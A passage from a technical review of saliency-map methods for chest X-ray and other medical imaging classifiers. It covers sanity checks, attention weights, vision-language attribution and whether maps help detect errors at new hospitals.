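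The benefit of cropping or masking also varies with the network. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) found that tight lung masks reduced the detection of abnormalities. With loose masks, a ResNet50 got better at recognising X-rays with no findings, and its average AUROC for abnormalities stayed about the same. They conclude that developers should choose the mask to suit the network and the clinical purpose instead of applying one to every task.

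### Learning from where radiologists look

Unlike a lung mask, which is the same whatever the disease, a radiologist's attention depends on the case. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, recorded the attention of 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who traced the relevant areas of an X-ray with the cursor while explaining their reading aloud. The traces are deliberate, unlike eye movements, which the team did not record. Two readers' traces of the same image had an average IoU of 0.60.

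The team fine-tuned one vision-language model on the spoken reasoning alone and another on the reasoning and the coordinates of the traces. They compared each model's Grad-CAM maps with the radiologists' traces on 300 new images. Training on the coordinates did not bring the maps closer to the traces. The average correlation over ten findings fell from 0.083 to −0.004. The correlation rose for some findings, such as consolidation, and fell for others, including pneumonia, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart.

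Accuracy on 600 images from the NIH and MIMIC-CXR nevertheless rose from 52.3% to 62.7%. Most of the gain came from MIMIC-CXR, where the model trained with traces correctly classified 68.7% of the normal X-rays, compared with 35.3% for the model trained without them. Accuracy on X-rays with disease rose much less, from 45.3% to 49.3%.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the traces influenced the model without making its visual search more human. The maps may not support the claim about visual search, because both correlations are close to zero, and Sadanandan and Behzadan found that heatmaps of vision-language models failed to identify the regions that changed the answer. The model's search may have become more like the radiologists' in a way that Grad-CAM didn't detect, or it may not have changed.

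A direct test did not settle whether training with traces made the model rely more on the relevant region. When the team blacked out the region that defines a finding, the model trained with traces still reported the finding in 4% of cases and the other model in 6%, a difference well within chance. Both models also reported findings every time they received no image.

The radiologists' traces give reason to doubt that narrower attention is better. Radiologists who traced the widest range of areas agreed with the original report in 78.2% of cases, compared with 68.3% for those who traced the narrowest. All groups most often began near the upper midline of the chest, not in the middle of a lung.

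### When attention to the lungs is a training target

A saliency map mainly on the lungs is evidence that a network detects disease only to the extent that networks relying on shortcuts produce such maps less often. Training networks to produce such maps reduces this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two kinds of network are equally common, and that 80% of those that detect disease and 40% of those that rely on a shortcut have maps mainly on the lungs. The probability that a network with such a map is one that detects disease is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%. If training raises the two shares to 95% and 85%, the probability falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%, close to the 50% it would be without the map.

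Training a network to keep its attention on the lungs could also help by making it more likely to rely on signs of disease. A saliency map can't show whether this has happened, because the training penalty falls whether the network stops using a shortcut or keeps using it in a way the map doesn't show.

A network can easily keep using evidence from a confounding region without being penalized if the penalty considers only positive evidence, as in the guidance by Batchuluun and colleagues. Suppose one pneumonia network adds 6 units to the score when it detects hospital A's marker, while another adds 6 units to every score and subtracts 6 when it detects hospital B's marker. Both networks give the same score to any given image from these two hospitals. But the second network's marker evidence is negative, so the positive part of the map omits it and the penalty doesn't reduce it.

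A network could also use a marker in the corner of the image while its map highlights the lungs, because in a deep network a map cell over the lung can receive information from the corner. Earlier layers could pass information about the marker to the central cells, where its use would appear as attention to the lungs. None of these studies shows that a network did this, but the penalty on the map does not rule it out.

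Tests that the training did not target remain useful evidence. For a network trained with GradMask, occlusion is therefore better evidence than gradients, and a test such as the marker swaps of DeGrave and colleagues is better still. In the hospital task, GradMask raised the IoU by 0.17 for the input gradient, which it penalises directly, but by only 0.09 for occlusion, which it does not target.

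A shift in saliency towards the lungs is more informative when the network wasn't trained to produce it. Antony, Kakileti and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, studied COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays that WhatsApp had compressed. For the same network and patient, compression moved some of the attention out of the lungs. Training on several datasets and tasks at once reduced a score for saliency outside the lungs by about 35% on average compared with standard networks, and the predictions also changed less under compression. The training didn't reward the network for lowering this score, though the lower score doesn't prove that the network detects COVID-19.

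## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

A saliency map is evidence about a network only if it depends on that network. A method that only traced the outlines of the ribs would fail this requirement, however plausible its maps looked. Researchers therefore test saliency methods by changing the network or the image and checking whether the map changes too.

### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

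Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the best-known test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the map for the same image again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the two maps should differ greatly. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input, and in a separate experiment randomised one layer at a time. The networks classified photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

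The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

A second test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels (in this test, it matched over 95% of them on the training images), but its predictions on new images are no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a digit for such a network, and a person looking at the map would have seen nothing wrong.

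With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline and the absolute ranking persisted because the formula multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ). With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's brightness, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the image.

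This can inflate the chest's score even when the network has learned nothing. Suppose the chest covers 40% of an X-ray, black borders cover 30%, and everything except the borders is equally bright. Random gradients of uniform size would then put 0.4 / 0.7 = 57% of the absolute total on the chest, an enrichment of 1.43. Anyone who reports enrichment from integrated gradients should also report it for the same network with random weights.

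The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the similarity measure. Under SSIM, its maps for the photograph network stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because smooth maps with large empty areas resemble each other anyway.

Passing the test shows that the weights affect the map, not that the map is right. A method that computed a perfect map and then mirrored it from left to right would pass, because the mirrored map changes whenever the weights do. But if a laterality marker influenced the classifier, the mirrored map would show that influence in the wrong corner of the image.

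### Were the test tasks confounded?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the test's principle but dispute its conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. When an image shows a single digit on a black background, a trained network has to use the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps then agree because both are correct, so their agreement doesn't show a flaw in the method.

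In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to average over several tasks that the same image could belong to:

Λ(*x*) = Σₜ [*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*₀)] × P(*t* | *x*)

Here *S* is the saliency map, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and *M*₀ is the random network. The original test used only the natural task for each image.

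One set of tests used images that can contain an object irrelevant to the label. In one task, a digit appears with a rectangle, with a circle or alone. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, two photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object in the trained networks and both objects in the untrained comparison, as a method that reflects the model should.

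The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, so it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the network but not how reliably it does. It also doesn't show that the method is reliable for chest X-rays, where it did poorly in Sun and colleagues' test with planted marks. Yona and Greenfeld don't claim that it does, and they conclude that the randomization test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried pass the improved version.

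Their objection also applies to ordinary chest X-rays, which are more like the single digit than the pair of photographs. The chest is always in the middle, and even random filters respond to its edges. If a map stays on the lungs after randomisation, the method may be at fault, or the task may allow little change in the map.

### The weight test on X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the weight test on eight saliency methods, using InceptionV3 networks and two chest X-ray datasets, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. A method passed if the structural similarity (SSIM) between the trained network's maps and the random network's maps was lower than the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of the method's own maps.

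Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) later applied similar criteria to musculoskeletal X-rays in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*. The table compares their verdicts with those from 2018.

| Method | Photographs and digits | Pneumothorax X-rays | Musculoskeletal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Input gradient | Passed | Failed | Passed |
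| Guided Backpropagation | Failed | Passed | Not listed among the passes |
| XRAI | Not tested | Failed | Passed |

Only Grad-CAM passed every time. The input gradient and Guided Backpropagation each had different pass-or-fail results on photographs and pneumothorax images, so a pass applies only to the combination of method, task and measure that was tested.

The rule used by Arun and colleagues may explain part of the reversal. It is easier to pass for methods whose maps look alike from patient to patient, because random pairs of their maps are similar and so the threshold they must fall below is high. This could favour Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps of the centre of the chest.

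### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Most radiology benchmarks test whether the map finds the disease, not whether it reflects the model. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel of the map as a prediction of whether that pixel is diseased and computed the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a map of random values scores about the share of pixels that are diseased.

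| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the outlines in the training and validation images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI was significantly better than the average outline, which is the same for every patient regardless of the X-ray. For pneumonia, two of the eight methods, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

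XRAI had the best localisation but failed the weight test. It scores segments whose borders come from the image, not from the network. This probably helps its maps follow anatomy and may also explain why they were the most repeatable between training runs. A method can therefore score well for localisation partly by copying the structure of the X-ray.

A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School added human readers to the comparison, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Two radiologists outlined ten findings in the 668 X-rays of the CheXpert test set. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The team scored these three radiologists and the maps from seven saliency methods against the first outlines, using IoU and the hit rate, which is how often the single chosen point lay inside the outline.

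Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. The gap was widest for small and irregular findings, with an IoU 76% lower for lung lesions. Grad-CAM had the better IoU on consolidation and atelectasis, but this reflects radiologists' loose agreement on the edges of those findings as much as the quality of the maps. The radiologists had the advantage of knowing which findings were present. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026, with a hit rate of at most 0.575 for Grad-CAM and 0.888 for radiologists.

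### A wrong map, or a network that uses something else

A map can miss the disease because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly represents a network that relies on another part of the image. Comparing the map with an outline of the disease doesn't show which is the case.

| | Network uses the disease | Network uses a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | On the disease | On the marker |
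| Inaccurate map | Possibly elsewhere | Possibly on the disease |

Rajpurkar's team makes this point about its own results, and those for support devices illustrate it. The network detected the devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the highest point of the map lay on a device only 36% of the time. The network may recognise tubes and wires that the 14 by 14 grid is too coarse to trace, or it may recognise a bedridden patient from the AP view and infer the tubes. Developers should distrust the map in the first case and the network in the second. The lower right cell of the table is an even bigger problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because the localisation score there can be excellent.

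Telling the cases apart requires changing the region and observing the output. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 452 X-rays on which a radiologist had drawn a box around a finding. One of the systems they tested was an ordinary classifier, a logistic regression on image features from a network called RAD-DINO. Blacking out the box changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, while blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere changed 2.8%.

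The classifier therefore did not need the area the radiologist had marked in the great majority of these X-rays. The figure may understate how much it used that area, because some findings had several boxes and the team hid only one at a time, and because a yes-or-no answer can stay the same even when the probability falls a lot. For findings with a single box, though, the share was still only 7.4%. A benchmark that treats the radiologist's outline as the correct answer will therefore often count the network's behavior as an error in the map.

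Another approach is to build a network whose map can't misrepresent it. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) describes a classifier that scores an X-ray patch by patch and combines the scores, so the map consists of the scores used to compute the output. Its average AUROC on the ten findings of Rajpurkar's benchmark was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. If the map misses a finding, the error comes from the network, not from the method used to make the map. The network can still use shortcuts, because a patch can show a marker or the grain of a particular scanner.

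### When the output changes and the map does not

The weight test changes the network, but Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, kept it fixed and made subtle changes to 191,229 CheXpert images. To test sensitivity, they designed changes that alter the prediction and checked whether the map changed too. To test robustness, they designed changes that alter the map and checked whether the prediction changed too.

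The summary card *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023) describes the score. If *p* and *s* are the prediction and the map for the original image, and *p*′ and *s*′ those for the altered one, then

PSC = correlation of *D*(*p*, *p*′) with *D*(*s*, *s*′),

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. A PSC of 1 would mean that the map and the prediction always change in proportion.

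The best of seven methods reached 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the AUROC of a commercial prototype by 8.6% without access to its internals and without affecting its saliency maps. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of X-rays identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so a person couldn't rely on noticing the changes.

These images are a worst case because the team searched for alterations that would change the map or the prediction without a matching change in the other. The results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens on unaltered X-rays. Part of the low sensitivity may come from the way sensitivity is scored. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares distributions, so each map must first be rescaled to sum to 1. If an alteration halves every cell of a class activation map, the class score moves halfway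 to the bias, but the rescaled map stays the same because it keeps only relative values.

### Attention weights inside a transformer

Transformers seem to offer a more direct view, because they compute weights for parts of the image as they run. Each layer contains several heads. In each head, the summary token has a query vector *q*, and every patch *i* has a key vector *k*ᵢ and a value vector *v*ᵢ. The head computes

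*a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

and passes on the weighted sum Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The *a*ᵢ are the attention weights, and they add up to 1. A large *a*ᵢ means that the head takes much of its content from patch *i*. It doesn't reveal what that content is, or whether later layers use it for the diagnosis.

In a user study by Wollek and colleagues, radiologists rated maps built from these attention weights useful in 47% of pneumothorax cases and Grad-CAM in 39%. Much of that advantage came from cases the network got wrong, where they rated the attention-based maps useful 45% of the time and Grad-CAM 30%. The attention-based maps raised the radiologists' sensitivity only from 61% to 64%, a difference well within the uncertainty. These ratings measure how useful the maps are to radiologists, not how faithfully they reflect the network.

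#### A head that responds to corner text

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a single component that attends to text. They examined all 144 attention heads of ViT-Base/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, and head 10 of layer 8 stood out. On an X-ray with "D CLINO" printed in the top left corner, this head put 34.6% of its attention weight on one patch of the text. An even spread would give each patch 0.5%.

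They then ran 200 COVID-19 X-rays through the network and divided the average weight per patch in the top left corner by the average in the centre. The ratio exceeded 2 in 123 images (62%). It averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the rest. Of 200 NIH images, 79% had a ratio above 2.

The ratios overstate how much the head concentrates on the corner. In the affected images, the corner's nine patches had an average weight of 0.0164 each, or about 15% in total. That is three times an even share, but most of the weight went elsewhere, and the ratio is so large mainly because the centre received almost none. The central square also covers much of the heart and spine, so it is only a rough substitute for the lungs.

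To test whether the head was responding to the text, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with flat grey, but the head put even more weight on the grey patch. They then used inpainting, which fills an area to match its surroundings. The corner's weight fell in 79% of the images. Weight on the central region rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and stayed about the same in the others (0.99). This is good evidence that the head responds to the corner's content. It is less clear whether the content has to be text, because the affected corners also had higher local contrast, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe the head as a corner-contrast detector.

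To test whether the head matters for a diagnosis, the researchers next switched it off in a transformer of the same design that had been fine-tuned on CheXpert for five classes.

| Heads removed | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corner-text head | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| That head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

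Removing the head changed 10 of 200 predictions, six for affected images and four for the others. If the classifier depended on this head to read the text, predictions for the affected images should have changed more often. In a second fine-tuned classifier, for pneumonia, removing the head changed only 0.5% of predictions, again not disproportionately for affected images.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the network holds the text signal redundantly, so other heads replace the missing one. They take the three-head result as proof that the signal isn't merely weak, and conclude that tests of a classifier's output can't detect this kind of shortcut. Redundancy is plausible, since many parts of an X-ray can reveal which hospital took it.

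The same numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the classifier doesn't use the head for its diagnosis. In that case, removing it would change a few predictions at random, at similar rates in both groups. The three-head experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because neither predicts an excess. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two additional heads because their weights were concentrated, and report no evidence that either one attends to the corner. The experiment is also small. With six and four changed predictions, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −7 to +6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate excess.

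Comparing the classifier's diagnoses before and after inpainting would decide the matter, but the paper reports only how the attention weights changed. If erasing the text changed the diagnosis and removing the head did not, redundancy would be the better explanation. If neither changed it, there would be no sign that these diagnoses depend on the text. DeGrave and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped markers between images.

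Another reason for caution is that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head in a network that had never been trained on an X-ray, so it can't have learned that certain lettering goes with disease. It probably learned to respond to small, high-contrast details in photographs. A classifier could use such a head in a shortcut, but only if it also learned to connect the lettering to the label.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned the network on X-rays, and the share of affected images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images. They suggest that training may have reinforced the network's focus on text because text predicts the label. But they used only 200 images, and the result would be the same if training had hardly changed the head. They also didn't compare training with and without the text, which they name as the most important next step.

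#### When attention weights pool the evidence

In some pathology models, attention weights are more closely connected to the diagnosis than in an ordinary transformer. A microscope slide is too large for one network to process at once, so these models divide it into patches, compute a feature vector *h*ᵢ for each, and add the vectors together, weighted by attention, to get Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. Only this sum reaches the layers that make the diagnosis, and a patch with an attention weight *a*ᵢ of zero adds nothing to it. In an ordinary transformer, the patch's content could still reach those layers through other heads and layers.

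Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, tested four such models by adding patches of tissue from other organs, as can happen by accident in a laboratory. The foreign patches often received more attention weight than the patient's own tissue, and they caused errors. In a model for prostate cancer, adding 0.033 square millimetres of highly weighted bladder patches caused false positives in 97% of cases.

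Even here, a high weight didn't guarantee a large effect. A model that estimates the age of a pregnancy from the placenta gave umbilical cord some of its highest weights, but its estimates remained accurate. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear layer follows the pooling, and foreign tissue takes a share *a* of the total weight. The new output is then

*z*_new = (1 − *a*) × *z*_patient + *a* × *z*_foreign,

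where the two terms on the right are the outputs that each tissue would produce alone. If these are equal, the output doesn't change even when *a* is large. The models in the study have further layers after the pooling, so the formula is only a guide, but the effect still depends on both the weight and the content. For a chest X-ray transformer, where information has many more routes, attention weights alone are weaker evidence again.

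### Attribution in vision-language models

Sadanandan and Behzadan found a vision-language model whose answers hardly depend on the X-ray, and Lotfinia and colleagues found another. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to their yes-or-no questions even when they swapped in another patient's image. A language model given only the question scored 55.3% on the full set, ahead of two models that were given the image.

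Three of the vision-language models did use the X-ray. Blacking out the radiologist's box changed 18% to 34% of their correct answers, compared with 10% to 15% for a box of the same size in a matched position. Most of their correct answers did not change, so the radiologist's box is an unreliable standard for judging these models' maps too.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with this problem by selecting the cases first. They asked six models whether a particular finding was present and kept a question only if it passed three checks:

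- the model answered correctly;
- the answer flipped when an image editor removed the finding from the marked area;
- the answer stayed the same when the editor changed everything outside that area.

In the remaining cases, the marked area did determine the answer, so a map that misses it is wrong about the model. Few cases remain; for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, only 2.3% of the questions passed all three checks.

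The team tested 11 existing methods. The table gives the IoU with the marked area, in percent, for direct answers on three collections. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers, and gradient-weighted attention multiplies attention weights by gradients.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
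| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored respectably only because it marked practically the whole image. Its recall was therefore 100% or just below, and its IoU was the share of the image that the finding covers. None of the other existing methods had a higher IoU on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. The cut-off for turning a map into a box accounts for some of the poor results. When the team tuned the cut-off for each model, the overall IoU of integrated gradients doubled from 13% to 26%, still well below the 38% of MedFocus.

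MedFocus is the team's own method. It outlines 11 anatomical structures, such as each lung and the heart, by matching the X-ray to a labelled reference image. It then blacks out a box around each structure, and around some combinations of them, and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes:

Δ = Σₜ max(0, log *p*(*y*ₜ | original image) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | masked image))

Here *y*ₜ is the *t*-th word or word fragment of the answer, and each probability also depends on the question and the preceding words. MedFocus returns the structure with the largest Δ as the explanation, or the whole image if no box lowers the probability of the answer by more than a quarter.

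MedFocus's lead comes partly from how the comparison was set up. MedFocus finds regions by changing the image and observing how the model's output changes, and Xiong and colleagues chose the test cases the same way. It also takes its list of structures from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it does best. On VinDr-CXR, it is only slightly ahead of plain occlusion.

MedFocus's main limitation for detecting shortcuts is its list of structures, which contains parts of the chest but no markers, borders or text. It therefore can't identify a laterality marker as the reason for an answer. The test cases couldn't have revealed this weakness, because the third check removes every question whose answer depends on something outside the marked area.

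## Whether a map on the chest signals a correct prediction at a new hospital

Developers can examine many saliency maps to audit a network as a whole, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they found that the maps often highlighted markers and shoulders. A hospital can also show a map beside each prediction, hoping that a doctor will distrust the prediction when the map highlights the wrong place. This second use requires a network's maps to differ between its right and wrong predictions. Suppose a network relies on the laterality marker in every X-ray and is right 80% of the time. An auditor would see the problem in the maps, but a doctor couldn't tell which fifth of the predictions to reject, because the marker would stand out in every image.

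Such a warning would be most valuable at a new hospital, where nobody yet knows which mistakes the network makes. It would also have to improve on a simpler warning, the probability that every classifier already outputs. A prediction that barely passes the threshold is more likely to be wrong than one far above it.

### Enrichment against confidence at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can provide this warning. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on NIH images and tested both on 25,554 X-rays: 21,834 from the NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with a finding as one decision. The labels cover 12 findings at the NIH and in Hanoi and eight at Stanford, so each network made 303,768 decisions.

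A network makes a positive call when its probability *p* for a finding exceeds a threshold *t*, which the team tuned on NIH images. The team measured confidence by how far the two are apart in log odds:

*m* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*t* / (1 − *t*)]

For DenseNet-121, 64% of positive calls were wrong at the NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. The network still ranked patients well, and its average AUROC in Hanoi, 0.893, was higher than the 0.829 it reached on the same ten findings at the NIH. The thresholds transferred much worse than the rankings. At Stanford, the share of edema cases that the network detected fell from 42% to under 1%, although its AUROC for edema was 0.83.

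The team fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Correct positive calls have more concentrated maps than wrong ones.
3. Adding the map's concentration to a measure of confidence improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

Enrichment, the chest's share of the map divided by its share of the image, measures how concentrated the map is on the chest. The first hypothesis held for DenseNet-121 when the team compared each finding separately. Enrichment fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. With the transformer, it fell for some findings and rose for others. A hospital can therefore use a change in enrichment to detect that its images differ from the training images, but not to determine whether the predictions have become less reliable.

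The second hypothesis matters most to a doctor looking at a single map. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong positive calls. The table gives the AUROC of each score for ranking correct calls above wrong ones.

| Network and score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
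| ViT-B/16, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

Confidence predicts errors only modestly well, but it did better than enrichment in all six comparisons. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's positive calls were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment gave a slightly higher error rate than keeping every call.

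To test the third hypothesis, the team fitted a logistic regression on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment as an input. Both versions used confidence and the agreement between the outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. Among positive calls, the largest improvement from adding enrichment was 0.0048, for the transformer at Stanford. The confidence intervals exclude any gain above 0.011 at all three sites, for both positive and negative calls.

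Despite this result, a map clearly off the chest could still signal an incorrect prediction. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive calls had an enrichment below 1, so the study mostly compares maps that were on the chest to some degree. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps had an enrichment below 1 for 21% to 51% of positive calls, but these maps agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP. The study also covers only one trained network of each design. Scoring maps against the lungs or the disease itself, instead of the broad chest region, might give a different result.

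### Why the relation changed between hospitals

In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered DenseNet-121's error-detection score from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after the regression accounted for the other two measures, so enrichment received a small negative weight. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right, so that weight moved the detector's scores in the wrong direction. Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, which is a little strong for enrichment by itself because the confidence interval for its NIH score of 0.484 reaches 0.502. A safer conclusion is that enrichment was of no use at the training hospital and modestly informative in Hanoi.

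Enrichment scores also rose with LIME and SHAP, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM. On up to 500 X-rays per site, the score rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

Much of the change probably came from case mix, meaning which findings the network predicted at each hospital and how often it was wrong about each one. Some findings have more concentrated maps than others, whether or not the prediction is correct. At the NIH, the median enrichment was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration, a vague term for a white area in the lung.

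Suppose a network makes 100 enlarged-heart calls and 100 infiltration calls. Suppose also that every enlarged-heart map is more concentrated than every infiltration map, and that within each finding, enrichment is unrelated to whether the call is correct.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls of an enlarged heart | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Correct calls of infiltration | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
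| Score of enrichment over all calls | 0.45 | 0.75 |

At hospital B there are 90 correct and 110 wrong calls, which make 9,900 pairs of one correct and one wrong call. In 70 × 80 = 5,600 pairs, the correct call is an enlarged heart and the wrong one an infiltration, so enrichment ranks them correctly. In 20 × 30 = 600 pairs the findings are reversed, and enrichment ranks them incorrectly. In the other 3,700 pairs both calls are for the same finding, and each pair counts as half. The score is therefore (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900 = 0.75, even though the map doesn't help a doctor who already knows which finding the network called to judge whether that call is correct.

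The real data partly fit this pattern. DenseNet-121 predicted infiltration on 195 X-rays in Hanoi, but radiologists found it on only 58, so at least 70% of these low-enrichment predictions were wrong. When the team scored each finding separately, enrichment had a median score of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Enrichment was better than chance for only 3 of 20 finding-site combinations, compared with 14 for confidence.

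The labels and views also differ between the sites. A program extracted the NIH labels from reports, so some apparent false positives there are probably real findings, and their maps look like those of correct predictions. Refitting the detector on labelled images from Hanoi corrected the sign of the weight but did not fix the underlying problem. Enrichment then improved the score by 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

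#### Confident false positives

A confident false positive usually has a map on the chest. In a network that ends in average pooling, the map's total rises and falls with the class score, so a high score needs strong evidence somewhere in the image. In a false positive, that evidence often comes from a misleading pattern where the disease would be, such as a harmless scar in the lung that resembles a tumour.

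Among positive calls, enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. Enrichment measured something separate from confidence, the location of the evidence, but that location was only weakly related to whether the call was correct.

#### Missed findings

The pattern was different when DenseNet-121 predicted that a finding was absent. Its maps were more concentrated on the chest when it had missed the finding than when the finding was really absent. In Hanoi, a random correct negative had higher enrichment than a random missed finding only 22% of the time. Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as a near miss, with evidence in the right place but too weak to pass the threshold.

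The study's strongest evidence for maps comes from detecting missed findings at Stanford. If low enrichment is treated as the sign of a correct negative, enrichment detects these misses with a score of 0.70, the same as confidence. Adding enrichment to the detector improved detection by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, but only after the team refitted the detector on labelled Stanford images. With the NIH weights, the gains were at most 0.008. A hospital with such labels could also use them to adjust the classifier's thresholds, which would probably help more, given how many edema cases the old thresholds missed.

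### Studies in which wrong predictions had maps off the lungs

In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) report the opposite pattern. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet50 and a transformer to recognise lung cancer in CT images (X-ray cross-sections of the body) and explained the predictions with LIME. The highlighted superpixels were mostly outside the lungs in every misclassified image, but mainly inside them for correct predictions. They conclude that errors are systematically linked to where a network's attention falls.

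The paper doesn't give the number of errors, but it must have been very small, since the three accuracies, 97.91%, 98.61% and 93.75%, fit a test set of 144 images with three, two and nine errors. Different networks may have misclassified some of the same images. Poudel and Veksler judged the maps by eye, apparently after sorting the predictions into right and wrong, so their expectations could have influenced their judgement. They also pooled false alarms and missed cancers, which behaved differently in the larger study.

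Poudel and Veksler's other main result is that the networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. They take this to mean that the networks reason in fundamentally different ways. LIME hides superpixels at random, so two explanations of the same network also differ somewhat. Without a figure for that variation, it isn't clear how much of the disagreement between the maps comes from the networks.

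*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, the study in which a DenseNet's pneumothorax maps clustered in the upper right lung, found mixed evidence. The maps for the model's confident false alarms looked like those for its confident correct detections, which agrees with the larger study. But the maps for its confident misses fell on the edges of the image, which suggests that a map off the lungs could reveal an error.

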